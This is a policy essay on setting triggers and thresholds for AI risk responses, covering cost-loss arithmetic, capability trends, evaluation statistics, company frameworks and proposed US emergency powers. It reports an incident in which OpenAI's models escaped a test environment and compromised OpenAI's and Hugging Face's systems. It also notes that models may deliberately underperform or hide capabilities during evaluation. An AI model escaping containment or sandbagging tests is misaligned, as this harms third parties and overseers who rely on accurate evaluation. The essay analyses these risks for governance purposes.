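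The weak point of uplift is that its present value is uncertain. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but staff can misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the formula puts full automation of coding in the spring of 2030 if today's uplift is 1.04, and in September 2027 if it is 4. This gap of about two and a half years comes only from who measured today's uplift and how. If a trigger named an uplift of, say, 3 without naming the method of measurement, it would already have fired according to the survey but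 would be a long way off according to the study.

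## Setting the threshold: costs, errors and lead time

Anyone who sets a trigger at an uplift of 3 needs a reason for choosing 3 over 2 or 5. The choice depends on how probable the harm must be before the response is worth its cost, and on how long the response takes compared with how fast the indicator is moving. Each has a short formula, with inputs that people have to estimate. Disaster relief agencies already release money based on forecasts, and their experience offers some evidence of how such rules work in practice.

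### When a response is worth its cost

The cost-loss rule comes from decisions about the weather, such as whether to grit a road before a possible frost. A response costs C whether or not the harm arrives. If the harm arrives and nobody has acted, the loss is L. Let p be the probability of the harm and e the fraction of the loss that the response averts. Someone who does nothing expects to lose pL. Someone who acts pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

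C + p(1 − e)L < pL, or p > C/(eL).

If the response averts the whole loss, e is 1 and the threshold is C/L. With C = 2 and L = 100, in the same units, that is 2 per cent. If the response averts only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent. At a probability of 3 per cent, doing nothing has an expected loss of 3. The fully effective response costs 2, so it is worth taking. The half-effective response also costs 2 but leaves an expected loss of 1.5, for a total of 3.5, which is worse than doing nothing.

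In the earlier example of halved research times, the chance of danger was one in three, which would justify any response that costs less than a third of the loss it would avert. But a government usually has several responses to choose from, and comparing each only with doing nothing can mislead. The next table again uses invented numbers and L = 100. Its last two columns give the cost of each response plus the expected remaining loss.

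| Response | Cost | Share of loss averted | Total if p = 25% | Total if p = 33.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 25 | 33.3 |
| Extra testing | 2 | 30% | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Halt to development | 20 | 90% | 22.5 | 23.3 |

The halt is better than doing nothing once p passes 20/90, or 22 per cent. But the halt costs 18 more than extra testing and averts 60 more of the loss, so p must pass 18/60, or 30 per cent, before the halt is better than testing. A planner who had not considered testing would order a halt too soon if p were between 22 and 30 per cent.

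The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a developer would bear the full cost of a response but only 5 per cent of the harm. With C = 2, L = 100 and e = 1, the public would want the developer to act once the probability of harm reaches 2 per cent, but the developer's own threshold would be 2/(0.05 × 100), or 40 per cent. Even if it applied the rule honestly and used the same evidence and forecast as everyone else, it could wait far longer than the public would want.

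For the worst outcomes, L is so large that the rule gives almost no guidance about timing. If L were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.02 per cent, and nobody can distinguish a 0.02 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe from a 0.2 per cent chance. A precaution this cheap compared with the loss should be in place all the time. Triggers are more useful for expensive responses, where the threshold is high enough for evidence to move a reasonable person's estimate across it.

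### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a harm that occurs when the trigger hasn't fired, and a false alarm is a firing when no harm was coming. For a given indicator, a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. With C = 2, L = 100 and e = 1, a false alarm wastes 2, while a miss costs 98 more than acting would have. Since 98 is 49 times 2, it is worth accepting up to 49 false alarms to avoid one miss. If every firing came when p was exactly 2 per cent, 49 out of 50 would be false alarms, and the trigger would still be set correctly. The overall record would look better, because some firings would come when p was well above the threshold.

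After several false alarms, some of the people who have to carry out the response may stop complying, which reduces e. Suppose everyone complies at first, and a tenth of those still complying stop after each false alarm. After seven false alarms, 0.9⁷ or 48 per cent still comply, and the break-even probability has risen from 2 to about 4.2 per cent. If the planner leaves the threshold at 2 per cent, some firings now cost more than they save. If the planner raises it, there will be more misses. A false alarm therefore costs more than C, because it also makes the next response less effective, and a threshold calculated from C alone will be too low.

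The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the sceptics in the coalition behind company triggers would probably be among the first to lose patience with false alarms. This is another argument for a less disruptive first response, because a month of extra testing that turns up nothing loses less goodwill than a month's halt.

### Firing early enough

The threshold also has to leave enough lead time for the response. Suppose an indicator doubles every d months and reaches the danger level X at some future date. If measurement and response together take r months, the trigger has to fire at least r months before that date, when the indicator has r/d doublings still to go. The threshold is therefore

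T = X / 2^(r/d).

The r months must cover the time from when a model crosses the threshold until the response is working. If evaluators test every three months, a model may cross just after a test, so r must include the full three months. If it takes another month to run the test and agree on the result, and five more to put the safeguards in place, r is 9. The threshold is then 1/2³, or one eighth, of the danger level if the doubling time is three months, and 1/2^4.5, or about one twenty-third, if it is two months.

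The next table keeps r at nine months. Its last column shows what happens to a planner who fixed the threshold at one eighth but was wrong about the speed.

| Doubling time | Correct threshold, as a share of the danger level | Time from one eighth to the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 64% | 42 months |
| 5 months | 29% | 15 months |
| 3 months | 12.5% | 9 months |
| 2 months | 4.4% | 6 months |
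| 1.7 months | 2.5% | 5.1 months |

A mistake about the danger level matters less when growth is fast. If the true level is half what the planner assumed, the danger arrives one doubling early, so three months early when d is 3 and fourteen months early when d is 14. A mistake about the doubling time is more serious because it changes the length of every doubling between the threshold and the danger.

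A lower trigger gives more lead time but causes more false alarms. A trigger at one twenty-third of the danger level fires while the harm is still several doublings away, and the trend may flatten before it gets there. Shortening the response time, r, avoids this trade-off. With a doubling time of three months, cutting r from nine months to three raises the threshold from an eighth of the danger level to a half. Much of the cut could come from work done before the trigger fires, such as drafting the legal order, hiring the evaluators and building the secure facilities.

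### TasteVal: a rate that changed

On one measure, AI research capability has recently been doubling at about the speed in the worked example. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, which they call experimental research taste. Each of their eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research. The model under test describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it on a single high-end processor, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of computing. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and budget. The best human attempt on each task served as the baseline.

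Their main indicator is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0).

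Suppose that in November 2025 a regulator writes a trigger on this indicator, assuming that a multiplier of 16 is dangerous and that a response takes nine months. With a doubling time of 14 months, the threshold is 64 per cent of 16, or about 10. A month later the trend changes. At the new rate the multiplier goes from 10 to 16 in about two months, so the response arrives seven months late, even though the regulator made no error on the evidence available.

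With the new doubling time, the threshold would be 2, one eighth of 16. Opus 5.5's central estimate is already above that, but the interval extends from well below 2 to more than 4. The uncertainty is nearly a factor of two in each direction, or about three months of growth. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in the multiplier of any particular model. Their confidence in the trend helps someone who needs to know d, but the uncertainty about individual models makes it harder to declare that a given model has crossed the threshold.

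It also took time to discover the change. The trend broke in December 2025, and the paper appeared ten months later, in October 2026. That delay is longer than the whole response in the example. Part of that time went into building a new benchmark. Even with the benchmark ready, nobody could have estimated the new slope until developers had released several more models.

One remedy is to define the trigger by the time remaining instead of by a fixed level. It would fire when d × log₂(X/x), where x is the latest measurement, fell below r. The threshold would then fall as growth sped up. Someone would have to re-estimate d regularly, and the choice of which models to include could change the estimate, so the agreement would need to specify the method. A cautious version would use the short end of the interval for d, here 1.7 months. That would put the threshold at a fortieth of the danger level,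 and the trigger would have fired long ago.

Here too, the answer depends on the indicator. TasteVal also records the quality of each model's final result, regardless of computing used. That measure has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration, so a regulator who had chosen it would have seen nothing unusual in the same runs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, reports a similar split, with progress speeding up on three of its four measures of capability. The fourth is based on a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such restrictions.

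### Pretraining loss: a second acceleration

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes this loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity, OpenAI's unit for the loss, falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He suggests that developers commit to limits they will not cross until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

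Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), fitted two straight lines to the figures, which measure the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Because the fit is a straight line, the lead-time rule sets the threshold at the danger level plus the amount loss will fall during the response time of r months. If safeguards have to be ready when loss reaches 0.70 and the response takes nine months, the threshold depends on how fast loss is falling. At the old rate, loss falls by 0.0165 in nine months, so the trigger should be about 0.717. At the new rate, it falls by 0.117, so the trigger should be 0.817. A developer that had set its trigger at 0.717 using the old trend would have less than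 six weeks to respond if loss were falling at the new rate.

The faster rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the steep line reflects a company catching up, and a trigger at 0.817 would fire too early. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. A planner can't wait for the dispute to be settled, because waiting uses up lead time. If the first response takes few resources, it makes sense to assume the faster rate and accept the risk of a false alarm. For a halt, the slower rate deserves more weight.

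### Harm need not scale with a benchmark

The lead-time formula converts a danger level into a threshold, but the danger level has to be determined separately. A doubled compute multiplier means that a model needs half as much computing to match a result, which doesn't make the model twice as dangerous. Some harms require a nearly complete capability. A weapons protocol with one fatal error may produce nothing, in which case a small improvement that removes the error matters more than all the earlier progress. Harm can also fall while capability rises, if defences improve faster.

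Pretraining loss can stay nearly flat while capability rises. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that loss does not depend on that stage. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A trigger based on loss alone would not have fired when reasoning models arrived.

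TasteVal's tasks are closer to the capability that worries people, but they are tidier than real research because they use one processor and quickly return a clean score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' official submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. Progress that depends on new ideas could be slower than the three-month doubling suggests. On the other hand, the researchers had made little effort to get the best out of the models, whose runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

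When Jaffe and Sherburn also put their doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the probability of a runaway acceleration driven by better research taste alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They describe the calculation as a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that taste in real laboratories improves as fast as it does on their tasks. The revision affects a decision only if it moves p across a threshold. A response worth taking at 4 per cent was already justified at 51, but one that requires more than 60 per cent would become justified at 88, and the assumption about real laboratories then needs much closer examination.

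### Paying before the flood

Humanitarian agencies have had to settle the same questions about thresholds when committing money. In July 2020 the UN's World Food Programme sent cash to families along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh because a forecast showed a severe flood was coming. The agencies had agreed in advance on the trigger, the action and the source of the money, which was the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund.

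The trigger had two stages. The readiness stage, with ten days' notice, required more than a 50% chance that the river would exceed its once-in-five-years flow for three days in a row. It was met on 4 July, and staff started telephoning families on existing lists to check their details. The activation stage used a five-day forecast and a water level of 20.35 metres at one gauge, 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The forecast crossed 20.35 metres on 11 July, which committed the programme to paying. It sent the first transfers on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the gauge. Each of 23,434 households received 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for roughly two weeks of food. More than half received it on the first day, but one group was not paid until 30 July.

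The slow work took place in the cheap first stage, so r for the expensive stage was only a few days. In the 2019 flood, by contrast, cash from the same fund arrived about 100 days after the peak. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* calls the 2020 payment the fastest in the fund's history.

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) evaluated the pilot in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*. They could not randomise, so they compared families who were paid with families on the same lists who were not. The second group missed out because the programme had time to set up payments through only one mobile-money company, bKash, and could not reach every family by telephone. Interviewers telephoned about 9,000 households ten to twelve weeks later. The two groups were alike in most respects that the researchers could check, but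 the researchers had no data from before the flood, and the families who were paid had slightly more schooling.

The 2021 paper found that families who received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, a fall of 10 percentage points from 28 per cent in the comparison group. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, puts the reduction at 62 per cent, or 18 points from 29 per cent. That figure comes from asking about 1,400 households to recall the flood five months later. Both versions found a reduction, but its size is uncertain.

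It is harder to establish whether the money helped because it came early, since the study compares cash with no cash rather than cash before a flood with cash after it. The 2021 paper found no significant rise in the number of preparations that families made, while the 2026 version found a rise of 9 per cent, with more families evacuating their animals and buying food in advance. Among families paid on 14 July, those who had the money longer before their local peak did slightly better on two measures, but neither difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The best argument for speed is that these families would probably have waited about three months for help without the forecast.

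Pople and colleagues add a consideration that the basic cost-loss rule leaves out. If the flood had not come, the money would still have gone to very poor people, who would have spent most of it on food. Call the value of a response when no harm arrives b. Acting is then worthwhile when p × eL + (1 − p) × b exceeds C, which gives

p > (C − b)/(eL − b).

With C = 2, L = 100, e = 0.5 and b = 1, the threshold falls from 4 per cent to about 2 per cent. Better protection against the theft of model weights, for example, is useful even if the feared capability never appears, so it should have a lower threshold than a halt, which loses most of its value if the alarm was false.

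The pilot had very good forecasts, which Pople and colleagues attribute to decades of investment in hydrology and to favourable geography. They say that a less accurate forecast would reduce the benefit and that each new setting needs its own calculation. A river gauge is also far less ambiguous than an AI test.

### The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility

The World Bank built a much stricter trigger into its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, launched in 2017 to get money to poor countries faster during outbreaks. Funding had come slowly during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people. The facility's insurance part was worth $425 million, raised through bonds and swaps. Investors earned a high rate of interest and stood to lose their money if an outbreak met the published conditions. A separate cash part could pay out at its managers' discretion.

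The insurance paid out based on counts of confirmed cases and deaths rather than a forecast, and an outbreak had to meet several conditions at once. For Ebola, these included at least 250 deaths, at least 20 of them in a second country, and evidence that the outbreak was still growing. The conditions suited investors, who could check them and calculate the odds of losing their money. With a looser trigger, the insurance would have paid out more often, and donors would have had to pay higher premiums.

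An Ebola outbreak in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo killed more than 2,200 people between August 2018 and June 2020, about nine times the minimum for an insurance payout. The insurance still paid nothing, because it also required 20 deaths in a second country and only a handful of people died across the border in Uganda. The discretionary cash part contributed about $60 million. The designers had written their conditions with an epidemic like West Africa's in mind, in which the virus spread through three countries.

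COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but late. By the end of February 2020, China had reported more than 2,500 deaths and Iran more than 20. The insurance could not pay until twelve weeks after the start of the outbreak, and the growth in cases then had to pass a statistical test. The World Bank confirmed in mid-April that the outbreak had qualified. By then more than 100,000 people had died worldwide. The insurance paid about $196 million, divided among 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each.

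Both formulas help to explain the result. An outbreak that doubles every week grows 4,096-fold in twelve weeks, so a compulsory wait of that length uses up all the lead time that an early count could provide. Requiring several conditions at once also makes a miss more likely. If a real emergency has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of four conditions in time, and the conditions are independent, it has only a 41 per cent chance of meeting all four. Real conditions overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but every added condition can only lower it. An AI trigger would have the same problem if it required a dangerous test result, a second developer with the same result and a confirmed incident before anyone had to act. Each requirement would reduce false alarms, but the last could not be met until some harm had already occurred.

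## Measuring AI and deciding who declares a threshold crossed

The World Bank's pandemic insurance paid late, but it used numbers that health ministries were already collecting. For AI, developers hold most of the data, the available measures often conflict, and whoever declares a threshold crossed may also have to pay for the response.

### Compute, tests, incidents and economic data

| Indicator | What it measures | When it moves | How it can mislead |
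|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The resources that go into a model | Before the model exists | Better methods produce the same capability with less computing |
| Capability evaluations | What a model can do under test | After training, and before release if the developer tests then | Developers may train for the test or test half-heartedly, and a model may hide what it can do |
| Incidents | What has already gone wrong | After a failure | Companies may not notice or report failures, and the count rises as more people use AI |
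| Economic data | Effects on jobs, pay and output | Months or years after release | Many other things move the same figures |

A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts, so a compute threshold can trigger a policy before a dangerous model exists. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that figure.

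California's SB 53 also uses a compute threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures*, the rules' drafters acknowledge that such thresholds are an imperfect starting point. One reason is that they go out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 10²⁴ in 2026, and a new model with that capability would fall below the European threshold. Training a small model on the outputs of a larger one also gives the small model some of the larger one's ability for far less computing.

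The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would cover companies based on their spending on AI research and development, according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors. A leading developer's budget doesn't shrink when its methods improve, so the law would keep applying to it, although the budget doesn't show which of its models is dangerous. Compute and spending are useful for deciding whom to test, because testing is cheap enough that many false alarms are acceptable, but they are poor grounds for making a developer stop.

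Incidents are much stronger evidence, but they come late. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced, the models broke out of the isolated test environment. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The incident drew a reaction from legislators that benchmark scores had not. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

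Incident counts should be measured against the number of AI agents in use. If incidents double while the number of agents quadruples, each agent has become half as likely to cause one. The count also depends on how hard companies look for incidents. Under SB 53, developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that an updated version of the FRONTIER Act would go further and add civil penalties for near misses. Penalties for hiding near misses would improve the data, but penalizing the near misses themselves would give companies a reason not to look for them.

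### Choosing which capabilities to test

Companies wrote most of the early tripwires and explained little about how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for choosing tripwires. One is that a model with the capability would plausibly pose a new risk to society if it were widely available without special safeguards. Another is that the risk is hard to reduce, because a company can adopt an easy safeguard without waiting for a trigger.

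The third criterion is the scale of the damage. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. This rules out many candidates because people adapt. If AI made fraud much easier, for example, banks might respond to the first losses by improving their detection before the total became catastrophic. The description of a tripwire must also be specific enough to guide test design, and the capability should be one that might arrive relatively soon.

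He offered six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of those kinds;
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, measured for example by votes changed per dollar;
- greatly improving the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state;
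- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws;
- automating AI research, or greatly speeding it up.

Karnofsky called the list a sketch and expected further analysis to remove some items and add others. The last item has become much more pressing since he wrote. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, meaning AI systems would design their own successors without human input.

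For each tripwire, Karnofsky wanted a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For the first candidate tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help a real attacker, but no practical test could show this, so the developer should assume that danger is a strong possibility and act accordingly. Evaluators can also use the limit eval to design cheaper tests, such as sets of biology questions. Each should test something that a model would need in order to pass the limit eval.

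The company thresholds that Karnofsky quotes are much less specific. Google's referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert, OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's to a model that would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe. The wording hardly mattered while models did badly on easy tests, because they were below the threshold on almost any reading. Once models do well, someone has to decide what "significantly" means, and by then a product launch may depend on that decision.

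### What a test can rule out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers reached that point in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent in July. Neither company could rule out that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, though neither had established that it could. In August, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the company's early-warning level for a similar risk.

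A simple calculation shows why "could not rule out" is such a common result. Suppose an evaluator tests for Karnofsky's threshold, a 10 per cent chance that a novice succeeds, by giving 29 novices a harmless task of equal difficulty. If the true success rate were 10 per cent, the chance that all 29 would fail is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. So if nobody succeeds, the evaluator can rule out a crossing with about 95 per cent confidence. Establishing a crossing with similar confidence takes at least seven successes, since a true rate of 10 per cent would produce seven or more only about 2 per cent of the time. With one to six successes, the evaluator can neither rule out a crossing nor establish one.

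Whether the response then starts depends on who has the burden of proof. The table gives the chance that it starts under two rules. The first requires the developer to respond unless the trial rules out a crossing, and the second requires a response only if the trial establishes one.

| True success rate of novices | Respond unless ruled out | Respond only if established |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44% | Under 0.1% |
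| 5% | 77% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% (the threshold) | 95% | 2% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 36% |

The first rule would flag a model at half the threshold three times out of four, and the second would miss a model at twice the threshold almost two times out of three. More participants would help. With 100 novices, a model could have up to four successes and still be cleared, and a model with a true rate of 2 per cent would pass about 95 per cent of the time instead of 56 per cent. But a trial of that size is slow and expensive, and a developer releasing a new model every few months would have to keep repeating it. Anthropic found that its own models fell between the two rules, in a region it called a "zone of ambiguity".

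The calculation also assumes that the trial captures the model's full capability. If the evaluators don't know how to draw that out, or the model deliberately underperforms, the measured rate will be too low no matter how many novices take part.

### How precisely companies define their thresholds

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped develop the risk-management standard they based the criteria on. That standard draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

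Their ideal threshold has two linked parts. A risk indicator measures how dangerous a model is, and a control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator reaches a stated level, the control indicator must reach its own stated level, or the company pauses. In the bioweapons example, the risk level might be seven successes among 29 novices. The control level might be a team of experts failing to extract the same advice from the protected model after 500 hours of trying. Both levels should follow from the company's risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept.

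The companies' scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Some companies measure risk relative to their competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules.

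Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall. It would score 75 per cent on governance, which covers matters such as audit and who makes decisions, but only 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds. A company with weak governance can therefore copy a good deal from its rivals, but no company has yet written thresholds worth copying in full.

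The scores reflect what a company has written down, which may be better or worse than what it does, and they record whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. Scoring also involves judgement. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field compared with industries that have had decades of practice. But vague wording already has legal consequences. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, and it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company that writes "may consider pausing" is very hard to fine for not pausing, so the law as it stands may encourage vague commitments.

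### A trigger for job losses

Official statistics avoid some of these problems, since a developer does not produce them and would find them hard to manipulate. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule to start payments to households automatically in a recession. It fires when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. If the low was 4.0 per cent, the rule fires when the average reaches 4.5 per cent. The figures come out every month, and nobody has to decide why people are out of work. The rule can still give a false alarm. It fired in the summer of 2024, partly because more people had started looking for jobs, and no recession followed.

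The rule has two gaps as a trigger for AI job losses. It looks back only 12 months, so it can miss a slow rise in unemployment. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 points a year, the rule would never fire, even after twelve and a half years, when the total rise would reach the 5 points that the Centre for Future Generations used to define job loss in its scenarios. The rule can also miss losses concentrated in one group. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so 0.5 points is roughly 850,000 people. If 2 million workers in their early twenties held jobs highly exposed to AI and 19 per cent of them lost those jobs, unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 points, even if none of them found other work.

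The obvious fix is to compare young people in exposed occupations with similar workers in less exposed ones, and to fire the trigger when the gap reaches, say, 10 per cent. Research published in 2026 suggests that the result would depend on the country and the measure used. *No Widespread Displacement*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. On that figure, the trigger would already have fired. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but finds no discernible fall in total headcount. A French trigger might therefore fire if it used hiring but not if it used employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to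 Head Topics, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to some other cause.

These findings come from different countries and measure different things, so they could all be correct. None of them shows how much of the change AI caused. Higher interest rates or a correction after a hiring boom could hit software and office jobs harder than others, which would produce the same gap between workers exposed to AI and those who are not. Economists may need years to separate the causes.

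How much evidence a trigger needs that AI caused job losses depends on the policy response. People who have lost their jobs need an income whatever the reason, so a government can extend unemployment insurance using a trigger based only on unemployment, with a longer look-back period to catch slow changes. Retraining aimed at exposed occupations needs somewhat more evidence, because the money is wasted if those jobs are about to recover. A levy on AI companies or a limit on the use of AI at work would need a finding that AI was responsible, and the companies would contest it. A legislature could write the unemployment insurance trigger now. For a levy or limit, it would have to specify the study design and who carries out the study, because otherwise each side would rely on its own economists.

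### Who makes the declaration

The developer has the best information about its own models and can act on it the same day. But because it also pays for the response, it may in good faith apply a much higher threshold than the public would choose, as the cost-loss example showed. The internal checks described in developers' frameworks are often weak. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from most frameworks who had the final decision or a veto, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government set the standards and to make independent audits mandatory, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

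An outside evaluator can correct for the developer's bias only if it has enough access and independence. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" that could see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill's other lead sponsor.

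A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026 has the same 72-hour deadline but no licensing. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price.

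A numerical example illustrates his objection. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold and each evaluator has an 80 per cent chance of noticing. If the government assigns one evaluator, the chance of a miss is 20 per cent. If the developer can sound out five and hire the most lenient, the crossing is missed if any one of the five would overlook it. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Every evaluator in this example is honest and equally competent, so the higher chance of a miss comes entirely from letting the developer choose. Licensing would raise the 80 per cent by excluding the worst evaluators, but under the FRONTIER Act the developer would still hire the evaluator.

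*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes government examiners instead. Federal teams would work inside the leading companies, as they do at major banks and nuclear plants, with full access to facilities and models during development. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, giving examiners a common standard. The updated FRONTIER Act would reportedly also guarantee embedded access for private verifiers. Being on site shortens the delay between a crossing and its discovery, which is part of the lead time. It would also let outsiders see models that a company uses only internally. Examiners who spend years beside one company's staff may come to see its risks as the staff do, and moving them between companies would help.

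### Emergency powers

Finding that a model is dangerous is a separate step from ordering a company to stop. American proposals from the second half of 2026 differ on which body can give that order, and none had become law by late November.

| Proposal | What has to be true | Who gives the order |
|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" bill, July | Certain emergency situations | Department of Homeland Security |
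| FRONTIER Act, July | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft, published in October | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| California recommendations, 18 November | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain its system | State officials |
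| SAFE AI Act outline, 19 November | "Serious and immediate danger" | Federal government |

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the first of these. The entry for the FRONTIER Act follows the summary on BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies.

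A panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom made the California recommendations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists state-set baseline standards, independent testing at every stage of a model's development and use, and authority to order an immediate shutdown. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, adds that the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to act themselves. This lets the company, which has the most information, act first, but any time it spends refusing delays the shutdown.

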